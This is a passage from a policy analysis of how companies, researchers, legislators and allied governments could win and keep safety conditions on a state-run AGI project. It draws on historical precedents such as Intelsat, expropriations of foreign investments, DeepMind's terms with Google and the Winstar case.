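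The United States had reason to be generous because it wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a global satellite network needed ground stations in other countries. Under the interim agreement of 1964, it started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed the support of at least some Europeans.

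If members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra support required fell to 8.5%. The Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The allies accepted American dominance of Intelsat because it was temporary. The interim agreement required the US government to convene talks on a permanent one. The talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the country used the network. They also transferred management from Comsat, an American company, to Intelsat itself by 1979, and let members set up separate satellite systems through an agreed procedure.

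The United States had expected to lose influence, but negotiated anyway. It could accept this because its military had its own satellites, and a vote on commercial ones would not decide who dominated the world. It also still needed other countries as customers and as hosts for ground stations. An AI project, by contrast, might make the stronger country so powerful that it no longer needed its partners by the time they renegotiated.

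### Proposals for a joint AI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to AI. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would need the project's approval to train frontier models outside it.

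The United States would get 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would get 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that kept to the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, but companies would have no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting limits on the values it learns, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

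The allies' power to block major decisions would depend almost entirely on the rule about founders. If companies bought all the shares on sale, countries would hold only 77% of the total, and the American 52% would make up 67.5% of the voting shares, just over the two-thirds threshold. But the rule also requires two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, to agree, so any four allies could block a major decision. The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out this rule, so an ally that signed that version could have no veto.

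Starting a training run is also not on Forethought's list of major decisions, so the United States could begin one by simple majority unless the project's safety policy forbade it. Adopting that policy would take a two-thirds vote, so allies who wanted a pause rule would have to get it included in the policy.

Forethought would back up the votes with technical controls. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centers down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These controls would be harder to ignore than the Quebec Agreement because they would not exist only on paper. But American soldiers could take over the data centers in the United States, and engineers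 might find a way around the switches.

Like Intelsat, the project would start on temporary terms. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's history suggests why five years after AGI could be far too late for the allies. They would do better to renegotiate at fixed dates before then, while the project still needed their chips.

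Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. That might reduce the risk of a race, but it would also exclude the supplier whose refusal would hurt the United States soonest. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts this faster progress so that the project can get far enough ahead to slow down later. An ally that joined for safety reasons would have to trust that the project would slow down.

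Belfield's proposal, which he wrote in 2024 and posted in July 2025, gives allies much less formal power. The United States, its allies and leading companies would share the cost of very large computing clusters, beginning with a pilot project. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Belfield expects that the US government would inform and consult its partners but make the decisions itself, because it would not accept being outvoted.

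He argues that allies would still have some influence because they could bargain over terms before joining, raise concerns afterwards and leave if the others ignored them. They might start a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He says this would be very much a second-best option for them. A rival project would also slow the American one relative to China's, so the United States would have a reason to include its allies.

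Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter program, which is a mixed precedent because partners could threaten to leave but the United States could also expel them. In 2006 Britain, the largest foreign contributor, warned American senators that it might not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and upgrade them independently. It received assurances that December. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air defense system, although Turkey had helped pay for the program and its companies made hundreds of parts.

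### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is making the most ambitious allied request for AI safety. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

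People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The last guardrail is broader and says that AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, and Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help with testing.

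The reporting and inspection guardrails resemble the less demanding safety conditions that a holder might ask of a state project, but they are written for developers. If a government ran the leading lab, it would be reporting dangers to itself unless the agreement also required it to tell other countries. Britain could fix this with a sentence saying that the guardrails apply to governments that develop AI.

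The political problems are harder to fix. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that, according to a White House official, Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI policy even though its own officials were divided. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026) summarizes a Politico analysis that lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and splits within the British government among the obstacles.

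Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. That role may help bring China and the United States into the same discussion, but a broker does not normally threaten either side. Britain has not publicly offered anything, or threatened to withhold anything, to get American agreement. The G20 is also a poor place to use chip supplies as leverage, since neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is a member.

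Britain's bargaining assets include its testers' expertise, Google DeepMind's researchers in London and access to its market. For now, Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A law that made the same four guardrails conditions for selling AI in Britain would give American companies a reason to want the Compact, but it would also invite retaliation from Washington.

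### Could allies ask for safety together?

Allies are in a better position than AI companies to make a joint demand because no antitrust law stops governments from agreeing on terms. They also supply different things, so a deal with the Netherlands alone would leave the United States without Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory. Forethought recommends that a small group of democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States.

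A coalition would also increase what the United States would lose by carrying out its threats. Suppose the project is worth 100 to the United States with inputs from all four allies and 60 if any are missing, and the United States can inflict a loss of 30 on an ally by losing 5 itself. If one ally asked alone, Nash's bargaining rule would give it a condition that leaves the United States only 7.5 worse off. If all four asked for the same condition, the United States would lose 20 by punishing them all, and the rule would give them a condition that leaves it 42 worse off. The second figure is an upper limit because it assumes that each ally gains as much from the condition as the United States loses, and that none of them backs down.

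The larger problem is that allies may want other things more. Like researchers who threaten to resign, allies that demanded a safety condition would share its benefits with others who took no risk. The Netherlands has about one in 450 of the world's people, so if its government counted only the benefits to its own citizens, it would ignore nearly all the good that a pause rule might do. In contrast, it would keep the whole benefit of a new factory or a guaranteed supply of chips. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill 18 million Dutch people would still be reason enough for any Dutch government to act, but only if ministers believed that the danger was real and that their own demand would make a difference.

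Access is also easier to check. A government can count the chips it receives, but it cannot easily tell whether a secret project abroad paused a training run when it was supposed to. Allies also fear exclusion at least as much as an accident. Britain asked for information and a future bomb in 1943, and Belgium asked for money and reactors. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) similarly imagines countries threatening to withhold chipmaking components to get the leading project's model weights. If they succeeded, they would restore some balance of power, but spies would have more copies to steal and more governments could use the model recklessly.

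Some conditions would give allies both access and safety. A joint team of allied experts could test each new model before the project used it, and the project could report serious incidents to every member. Allied governments would then know what the United States was building and have their own evidence if it became dangerous. The United States would give up some secrecy but little speed. Allies are much more likely to unite behind these conditions than behind a pause rule, and the test results might later persuade some of them that they need the pause rule too.

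## When leverage peaks and how fast it disappears

Leverage depends on timing. A lab may have almost nothing to bargain with a year before the government decides to take control of AI development, and a great deal in the weeks after the decision. Once the government's project has its own staff and suppliers, the lab may again have very little.

### Four stages of a takeover

Before officials decide on a takeover, they feel little need for anyone's help. Suppose they would value closer cooperation with a lab at 30 and could get cooperation worth 25 from its competitors. The lab's leverage is then only 5, even if its technology is the best in the world.

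At this stage, officials also expect to lose little by making promises. If they see a 10% chance that a state project will ever exist, a condition that would lower the project's payoff by 20 looks like an expected loss of 2, and a lab with leverage of 5 could win it. The state bears the full loss of 20 only if the project goes ahead, and whether the condition survives then depends on how much leverage the lab has.

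The second stage runs from the decision until the project has its own staff. Officials now want results quickly but have little of what they need. The lab's leverage rises from 5 to the 40 used in the running example, and officials in a hurry also tend to concede a larger share of the gains.

In early operation, the project runs on the models and people it already has, and officials find out which holders of leverage they can do without. A mature project can train its own models, but it still needs things that must be supplied repeatedly, such as new chips and yearly budgets.

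The four kinds of holder do not peak together. The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

| Holder | Before the decision | Decision to staffing | Early operation | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Low | High | Falling, with a rise at each new model | Low |
| Researchers | Low, except for a few stars | High as a group | High for those who direct research | Low once AI can do their work |
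| Legislators | High only if a power is expiring | High if the president needs a law or money | Low between budgets and renewals | Low between budgets and renewals |
| Allied governments | Low | Moderate, because many chips are already in the United States | High, as the project needs more chips | Falling as American factories open |

Legislators lose most of their leverage on the day the president signs the bill, and regain some at the next deadline. Allies' leverage may peak last, because a growing project uses up the spare chips in American data centers long before new factories can replace Taiwan's.

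A mature project that had absorbed all the leading labs would be especially hard to hold to its promises. Davidson and Hadshar, who compared a single Western AGI project with several competing ones, point out that competitors have the expertise and the incentive to expose each other's malpractice. If the labs merged, outsiders would be less likely to notice if the state broke a condition, and the state would have less to fear from breaking it. A single project's internal checks would also be policy choices, so they would be easier to remove than competitive pressure. Davidson and Hadshar think centralization would probably do more harm than good, but they are very unsure.

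For a single state project, the United States is still in the first stage. The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies are further along, because it already uses their models and has signed several suppliers.

### What brings leverage down

If Congress authorized the president to requisition AI labs, its members would lose the leverage of withholding their votes as soon as the law took effect. The labs would lose leverage too, because a court would be less likely to stop a seizure. Congress can act quickly in an emergency. In 1918, it passed the Federal Control Act less than three months after Wilson took over the railroads.

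A transfer of model weights can take only hours, and the lab cannot reverse it. The transfer reduces the company's leverage much more than the researchers', because a government with a copy of a model still needs people who understand it.

Hiring those people takes longer. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, and a Top Secret clearance for one person often takes more than six months. But the state could shorten the wait by hiring lab employees who already have clearances. Researchers who want to bargain as a group should therefore watch whom the government is recruiting.

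The Pentagon found other suppliers faster than it had planned. Its memo of January 9, 2026 gave AI contractors 180 days, until July 8, to accept "any lawful use" terms, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*. By early May, about ten weeks after the ban on Anthropic, seven companies had agreed to classified work on those terms. Lovely lists them as Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. The signed contracts make the next refusal much less troublesome for the Pentagon, although they don't yet amount to working replacements.

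Automated research would most directly weaken researchers' leverage, but it would also weaken the company's. If a model could do the research needed to build its own successor, transferring its weights would give the state both the current model and a way to make the next one. The company would lose the leverage it had from supplying the current model and from being needed to develop later ones.

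### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Foreign investors have faced a similar loss of leverage. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, called this pattern the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

A poor country with copper may have neither the money nor the engineers to mine it. A foreign company could invest elsewhere, so the country offers it low taxes and generous terms. The company then builds a mine that it cannot move. Local people learn the work, and firms appear that could take over some of it. If the mine is more profitable than anyone expected, the original terms begin to look like a mistake. The government raises taxes, adds conditions and may eventually seize the mine.

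A wave of takeovers in the 1970s seemed to prove Vernon right. Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of international business, built the standard count, in which one "act" covers all the firms a country forced out of a single industry in a given year. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, reports 598 acts in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. A longer count has 703 acts from 1922 to 2006, more than half of them between 1970 and 1976. Mining, oil and agriculture accounted for 41% of the total and manufacturing for 24%.

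Vernon's theory does not easily explain this clustering. If each bargain wears out some years after the investment, takeovers should be spread over time, as investments are. Kennedy found that 28 of the more than 300 governments that had ruled those countries carried out 374 of the 598 acts. Nineteen of the 28 had come to power through coups, revolutions or violent struggles for independence. Kennedy argues that these governments were rejecting dependence on foreigners, and that calculations about bargaining power mattered much less.

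Minor, in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, puts more weight on economic trouble than on political violence. An earlier study of 50 countries had found that governments facing more internal violence seized more foreign property. When Minor repeated the analysis with the published data, changes in violence explained less than 7% of the variation in seizures between countries, and unstable export earnings were a better predictor.

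Neither account refutes Vernon, because a government needs a motive for breaking a bargain as well as the ability to manage afterwards. Together they suggest that an investor can lose its leverage but keep its terms for years, until a new leader or an economic crisis gives the government a motive to break them. The gain from breaking the terms can also change with the property's value to the government, and seizures in mining and oil have tended to follow movements in mineral prices.

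Takeovers became much rarer after the 1970s, and Minor (1994) found that the decline continued until 1992. Two of the explanations that Kennedy takes from Kobrin's work do not imply that investors had learned to protect themselves. By 1976 governments had already nationalized nearly all of the most sensitive industries, and many had become skilled enough to control foreign companies through regulation. Kobrin (1980), in *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs*, treats seizure as one of several policies that governments use to make foreign subsidiaries serve national goals. A company can therefore lose most of its original terms without being counted as seized, and so could an AI lab under soft nationalization.

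### Why technology changes the result

The best-known test of Vernon's theory outside mining and oil gave it much weaker support. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and measured a company's success by how much of the subsidiary it owned. Bargaining power helped explain ownership, but manufacturers, unlike mining companies, did not steadily lose that power. Power shifted toward governments where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to a global business. Where technology kept changing, companies lost power very slowly and sometimes gained it.

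Later work reached similar conclusions. Vachani studied American, British and European subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985, separating the result of each negotiation from the trend over several. Companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better at keeping their terms over the long run. In Mexico's car industry, bargaining power shifted in the opposite direction from the one Vernon described. The government was strongest when foreign carmakers first wanted to enter the market, and the carmakers gained power later as they built ties with local suppliers and offered more technology.

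Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, review these studies and conclude that bargains rarely obsolesced in practice. Even mining companies could sometimes protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside Chile and abroad. Anaconda had no allies inside the country and got nothing at the time.

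The difference between mining and manufacturing comes from what the government has after a takeover. A seized mine produces the same copper as before if somebody can run it. Algeria shows how a state can find those people. When it became independent in 1962, its oil industry had 9 Algerian managers and engineers and 562 foreign ones. By 1971, the year the government took majority control of the French oil companies, 970 Algerians and 381 foreigners held those jobs. The number of Algerian technical staff had risen from 370 to more than 9,000. Building that workforce took nine years, but the product had not changed in that time.

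A seized factory can keep making its current product, but it depends on the parent company for new designs, and often for key parts and export customers. A government that breaks its terms with the parent loses all of these.

An AI lab resembles both the mine and the manufacturer, because its existing weights keep working without the company, while its future models are like the manufacturer's next design. Suppose the government copies a model worth 100, no other lab can match it, and the copy falls behind the lab's newest work by 5 a month. After six months, the government would lose 30 by doing without the lab. The lab can therefore regain leverage it lost in the transfer, provided that neither a rival nor the government's own staff can build something as good.

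Kobrin's results are probably close to the best case for a lab. A foreign manufacturer could move new investment to another country and ask its own government for help, whereas an American lab would be bargaining with its own government. Many manufacturers also had products that nobody else could supply, while the leading labs have close rivals.

### DeepMind's terms with Google

The longest record of an AI lab bargaining for safety conditions comes from a sale between two companies. In 2014 DeepMind's founders were choosing between Google and Facebook. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as Lovely summarizes it, Facebook's offer would have paid the founders twice as much. But Mark Zuckerberg rejected a clause putting DeepMind's technology under an independent ethics board.

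Google accepted the ethics board and promised that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or, according to TIME, for surveillance. The founders had in effect paid for these conditions with their own money, and other holders with strong convictions may have to do the same.

The board was supposed to govern any AGI that DeepMind built. Its members included Larry Page, one of Google's founders, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival. It met only once, in 2015. Google later replaced it with general AI principles for the whole company.

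DeepMind's leaders failed to break away from Google in 2017 and failed to win more autonomy in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team. By 2024 Google was selling DeepMind technology to governments and militaries, including Israel's, as part of its cloud software. That May, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking their leaders to investigate military customers, cut off their access and set up a new body to keep them out. One employee told TIME, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more." Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the employees' requests.

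On February 4, 2025, Google dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, co-wrote the announcement. In August 2026, four months after Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon, Fortune reported that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive for a role in science and long-term strategy. DeepMind would not replace him, which three of its engineers saw as a further loss of independence.

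The ethics board probably failed so early because it was easy to neglect. It had no AGI to govern, and nobody outside the company could demand a meeting. Falling leverage does not explain the failure, because Google needed DeepMind's researchers at least as much in 2016, when their program beat a world champion at Go, as it had in 2014.

The military promise lasted about ten years, probably because Google had little to gain by breaking it for much of that time. In the 2020s, government cloud contracts and competition with OpenAI gave Google more reason to use DeepMind's technology everywhere. By then the founders who remained were executives of the company they had once bargained with. Hassabis defended the 2025 change by arguing that the world had become more dangerous. He may sincerely have changed his mind, but he was the person best placed to enforce the promise and he had helped to end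 it. The survival test assumes that the holder still wants its condition, which may not have been true here.

Google still exercises some restraint over military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Google officially cited a lack of resources. The withdrawal was voluntary, however, so Google could decide differently next time.

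### How long terms have lasted

The table compares DeepMind's terms with the other main cases. The peak is roughly when the other side most needed the holder, which is sometimes hard to date. For terms still in force, the years run to December 2026.

| Holder and term | Peak | Lost or kept | Years between | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators: independent Watergate prosecutor | May 1973 | Lost, October 1973 | 0.4 | One-off vote |
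| Anthropic: limits on military use | July 2025 | Lost, February 2026 | 0.6 | Both |
| DeepMind: ethics board | 2014 | Lost after 2015 | 1–2 | Sale, then continuing research |
| James Franck: a hearing for his views on the bomb | 1942 | Lost in practice, June 1945 | 3 | Continuing research |
| Britain: consent to use of the bomb | 1941 | Lost, January 1948 | 6–7 | Mostly one-off knowledge |
| Google staff: no AI for weapons | June 2018 | Lost, February 2025 | Nearly 7 | Continuing work |
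| DeepMind: no military use | 2014 | Lost by 2024–25 | 10–11 | Sale, then continuing research |
| Congress: return of the railroads | March 1918 | Kept, March 1920 | 2 | One-off vote |
| Allies: new terms for Intelsat | 1964 | Kept, February 1973 | 8–9 | Continuing |
| Belgium: a share in nuclear energy | September 1944 | Kept late, 1955 | 11 | Continuing uranium supply |
| Britain: joint decision on use of air bases | January 1952 | Still holds, at least on paper | Nearly 75 | Continuing |
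| British doctors: no salaried service by decree | 1948 | Still holds | 78 | Continuing work |
| Congress and scientists: civilian control of atomic energy | 1946 | Still holds | 80 | One-off vote |

Seven of the 13 terms failed, with the median failure about three years after leverage peaked. This is some evidence that leverage disappears quickly, but a term can last much longer than the leverage behind it. Britain had lost its lead in atomic research by the summer of 1942 but formally kept its right of consent until 1948. Google's weapons pledge also long outlasted the Maven protest.

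These terms survived even though their holders had little leverage, because nobody in charge gained enough from breaking them. They ended after Congress discovered the British veto and Google's view of military work changed. A condition that has lasted quietly for five years may therefore have no leverage to protect it, and its survival does not prove that its holders could still defend it.

Continuing to contribute seems to help a group keep its terms, but it is not enough. The doctors, the Belgians, the Intelsat members and the British with their air bases all kept contributing and kept their terms. DeepMind's researchers and Google's staff lost theirs even though they also kept contributing. The doctors had shown that thousands of them were prepared to stay out of the health service, whereas most of Google's researchers went on working after the company broke its promises, so it lost little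 by breaking them.

The success of two one-off contributions is more surprising. In 1918 and 1946, members of Congress cast one-time votes but still got lasting terms, because they wrote those terms into the same laws the president needed. The senators who confirmed Elliot Richardson in 1973 also cast a single vote, but in return they got a personal promise that lasted five months.

The sample is small and far from random. Three of the seven failures happened inside Google, and most of the surviving terms are much less demanding than a pause rule would be. The table omits holders who never won anything, such as Leo Szilard with his patents, and including them would make holders look even weaker. Recent concessions, such as OpenAI's clause on domestic surveillance, are too new to judge.

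### A month-by-month example

Under the survival test, a condition lasts as long as its cost to the state is no greater than the lab's leverage (D) plus any other penalty for breaking it (P). The table below follows one lab from month 0, when the president decides on a state project. The last column gives the smallest P that would protect a condition costing the state 20.

| Month | Event | Payoff with the lab | Payoff without it | Leverage (D) | Penalty needed (P) |
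|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | President decides on a project | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | Congress allows the state to requisition labs | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | Lab transfers its weights | 100 | 82 | 18 | 2 |
| 10 | Project has its own cleared staff | 100 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | Officials approve a rival supplier | 100 | 93 | 7 | 13 |
| 15 | Lab builds a model that no rival can match | 115 | 93 | 22 | 0 |
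| 20 | Rival catches up | 115 | 108 | 7 | 13 |
| 24 | AI does nearly all of the research | 115 | 113 | 2 | 18 |

Leverage alone protects the condition for only the first four months. The new model protects it again from month 15 to month 20, so a lab that keeps improving may get a second chance to bargain. A condition costing only 5, such as a good reporting channel, would be safe without any penalty until month 24.

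All the payoffs in the table are guesses. Some of the dates are loosely based on past events, such as the railroad act of 1918 and the Pentagon's search for new AI suppliers. The last three dates are guesses too, because nobody knows how long a lab could stay ahead of its rivals or when AI will do nearly all the research. If the state hired people who already had clearances, the event in month 10 could come in month 2.

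The order of events matters as much as the dates. Suppose the lab kept its weights on its own servers and let the project use the model from there. If the other events added as much to the state's fallback as before, leverage would stay at 25 until month 10 and then fall to 19. Without any penalty, the condition costing 20 would last ten months instead of four. The state could still seize the weights under its new powers, but the figure of 75 in month 3 already accounts for that.

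Conditions that become more burdensome can fail even sooner. Suppose a limit on automated research places a burden of 10 on the state at the start, and the burden grows by 1 each month. The limit passes the test in month 4, when the burden is 14 and leverage is 18. By month 10 it fails, because the burden is 20 and leverage is only 12. It would still fail in month 15, when the lab's new model brings leverage to 22, because the burden would then be 25.

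## Making conditions last after the leverage is gone

Under the survival test, a holder has two ways to protect a condition as leverage fades. It can slow the fall in its leverage (D) by staying necessary, or use the leverage it has at signing to arrange some other penalty for a breach (P).

### Why a broken bargain is hard to restore

If officials ignore a safety condition written into law, Congress often can't restore it. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why. Suppose limits on a state AI project run from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest). The president prefers 1, the Senate 5 and the House 7, and they compromise on 4. The agency in charge then acts as if the law were set at 2. Both chambers want to return to 4, but the president prefers 2 and vetoes the bill, so the compromise is lost even though nobody's preferences have changed. Unless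 Congress can override a veto, the agency can act anywhere between 1 and 7 without being overruled, because any correction would leave the president, the Senate or the House worse off.

The article, which extends its authors' 1987 theory, recommends constraining the agency before it acts. A law can require the agency to announce its plans, take comments and publish its evidence, which gives the groups behind the original bargain time to object before the policy changes. Procedures can also favor those groups directly by putting the burden of proof on the other side. A drug company must prove that a drug is safe before selling it, whereas regulators had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. A law requiring an AI project to prove that each new model is safe would help the cautious side in later disputes, whoever was in office.

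In a commentary printed with the article, Horn and Shepsle (1989) argued that a winning coalition must protect its deal from later coalitions too. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) calls this danger legislative drift and calls the danger that the agency itself will depart from the deal bureaucratic drift. The usual defense against legislative drift is an insulated board, and research cited by Gersen found that state legislators used such boards more when the political future was less certain. But insulation also keeps later politicians from correcting a board that grows too close to the project.

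The evidence that procedures protect the people they are meant to help is mixed. Gersen describes a study of how the agency that ran Medicare handled public comments on a new way of paying doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the people the new system was supposed to help. A right to comment might likewise do little for safety researchers if the project's contractors could comment too.

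### Authority that expires unless renewed

An expiry date on a project's powers or budget would give legislators the recurring leverage they already have over the Defense Production Act. It should be easy to negotiate, because officials who want a power now may not care much about a date several years away. The project's authority should expire, but the limits on it should be permanent, because officials could otherwise wait for the limits to lapse.

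Expiry dates fail when renewal becomes routine. Jones and Quandt (2025), in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, found that such laws work best when lawmakers might let something lapse and must actively choose to renew it. Kysar (2011) is more skeptical, arguing that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Security powers are especially hard to end. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* describes their tendency to expand and become entrenched in the executive branch, but still favors expiry dates because they force a debate. In 2024, Congress renewed Section 702, a major foreign surveillance power, for only two years, so lawmakers soon had to debate it again.

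For an AI project, a lapse that stopped only new training would be a more believable threat than one that stopped agencies from using models they already relied on. Losing those models could be so disruptive that lawmakers would never allow it, and officials would know this.

### Delivery in stages

Suppose a lab's contribution is worth 40 to the state, and the state would gain 5 a quarter by breaking a condition. If the lab delivers everything in January, the state can break the condition in February and lose nothing. If the lab delivers work worth 10 each quarter and stops after a breach, the state would give up the next 10 to gain 5, so it keeps the condition until the last delivery arrives.

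A fixed series of deliveries can fail because of the last one. If the fourth delivery is the last and the lab expects the state to break the condition afterward, the lab may refuse to make that delivery. The state then has no reason to keep the condition after the third, and by the same reasoning the arrangement can fail from the start. A series with no known end avoids this problem, which is one advantage of supplying new models for as long as the lab stays ahead. Otherwise, the lab needs another way to protect the condition after the last delivery.

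The United States used staged delivery in its 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea. North Korea froze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors, but it would not receive the key nuclear parts until it had satisfied international inspectors. When the deal collapsed in 2002, the reactors were years behind schedule and North Korea had not received the parts. Staging protected the side that delivered last, but it did not preserve the freeze, and the delays gave North Korea its own grievance.

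An AI lab could deliver in stages by running its models on its own servers and selling access by the month. Officials would object that the lab might cut them off during a war. Commercial software buyers handle a similar worry with escrow, in which an independent agent keeps a copy of the code and releases it if the supplier fails. But a president could seize the copy from an agent in the United States, and officials would find an agent abroad much harder to accept.

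### Enforcement from outside the project

An outside board or inspector makes breaches easier to discover, and others will know if officials ignore its findings. To be useful, the body needs a statute, its own budget, staff with security clearances and the right to enter data centers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members the way members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board are appointed. That board has up to five experts, who need Senate confirmation, and no more than three can belong to one party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates.

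A president might fire the overseers. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Congress had also tried to protect members of several boards from removal, but the Supreme Court let Trump remove some of them while their lawsuits continued.

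The best protection may be a law that requires the board to approve each training run and forbids acting members, so that no new run can start while the board is empty. A president who fired the members would then have to wait for the Senate to confirm replacements. If training could instead proceed unless the board objected, the president could fire the members and carry on. The state will resist an approval requirement because a slow Senate could halt the project by accident. Even with the requirement, a president whose party controls the Senate could fill the board with loyalists.

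### Rights to sue and the *Winstar* case

Courts will not stop Congress from changing a law, but they sometimes make the government pay for promises that the change breaks. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996).

About 435 savings banks failed between 1981 and 1983. By 1985 regulators estimated that closing all the insolvent ones would cost $15.8 billion, but the federal fund insuring their deposits held $4.55 billion. So they persuaded healthier banks and investors to take over the failing ones. In return, the new owners could count "goodwill", roughly the amount by which a failing bank's debts exceeded its assets, toward their required capital reserves. Congress forbade this in 1989. Regulators seized two of the three banks in the case for holding too little capital, and the third survived by raising private money. Seven of the nine justices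 agreed that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, though for partly different reasons.

The government argued that a promise to give up sovereign power counts only if the contract makes it in unmistakable terms. Four justices replied that the regulators had agreed to bear the losses if the rules changed, much as an insurer would, and that paying the banks damages left Congress free to legislate. Three others thought the promise was clear enough anyway.

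The government also relied on the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects it from contract liability for what it does as a lawmaker for the general public. In the 1925 case behind the doctrine, a merchant bought silk from the Army and lost money when the government-run railroads stopped carrying silk as freight. He recovered nothing because the embargo was a general measure. In *Winstar*, four justices rejected this defense because the contracts had dealt with the risk that the rules would change. Three of them added that a law does not count as "public and general" if its substantial effect is to release the government from its own bad bargains.

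A lab should write a pause clause as a promise to pay. The government would promise a stated sum if a change in law or policy led the project to train past the agreed limit, but it would not have to promise that Congress will never order faster training.

Even if a clause were well written, a court would award the lab money for a breach rather than order a pause. A lab may lose no money when the state skips a safety step, so a judge might award very little unless the contract fixed a sum. Courts also refuse to enforce sums that look like punishments. Lawsuits are slow, too. Glendale Federal, one of the three banks, sued in 1990, won $909 million in 1999, lost that award on appeal and got $381 million in 2004. The Treasury usually pays such awards from a permanent fund. Agencies are supposed to reimburse the fund for ordinary contracts, but the officials who broke the promise have often left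 by then.

Secrecy makes conditions even harder to enforce in court. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court found that state secrets prevented a fair trial of one of the main issues and left both sides roughly where they had been before the suit.

Members of the public would have even less chance in court, because a plaintiff must usually show a concrete injury, not just a danger that everyone shares. Researchers could be in a better position if their contracts promised two years' pay to anyone who resigned after an outside board found a breach. A researcher who wasn't paid would then have an ordinary claim for money owed. The clause would also make resigning less costly, which would increase both the researchers' leverage and the penalty for a breach.

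### Co-signatories and hostages

An agreement among several parties can require all of them to consent to any change. A state that breaks the terms risks its relations with every signatory. Getting every party to accept the same text is difficult, and a president may later leave the agreement. President Carter ended the US defense treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress. In 2023 Congress forbade presidents to leave NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or a new law. Allies who sign an AI agreement could ask for a similar statute.

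States sometimes gain by strengthening the people they make promises to. A medieval ruler who promised to protect foreign merchants could cheat one of them and lose little trade. A guild could stop all the merchants' trade at once, which made the ruler's promise believable and attracted more merchants. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, as summarized in Wikisum's *Coordination, commitment, and enforcement*, argue that rulers encouraged guilds for this reason. A government could do something similar for AI labs by exempting them from antitrust law if they suspended work together, but only after an independent board had found that the government broke its promise.

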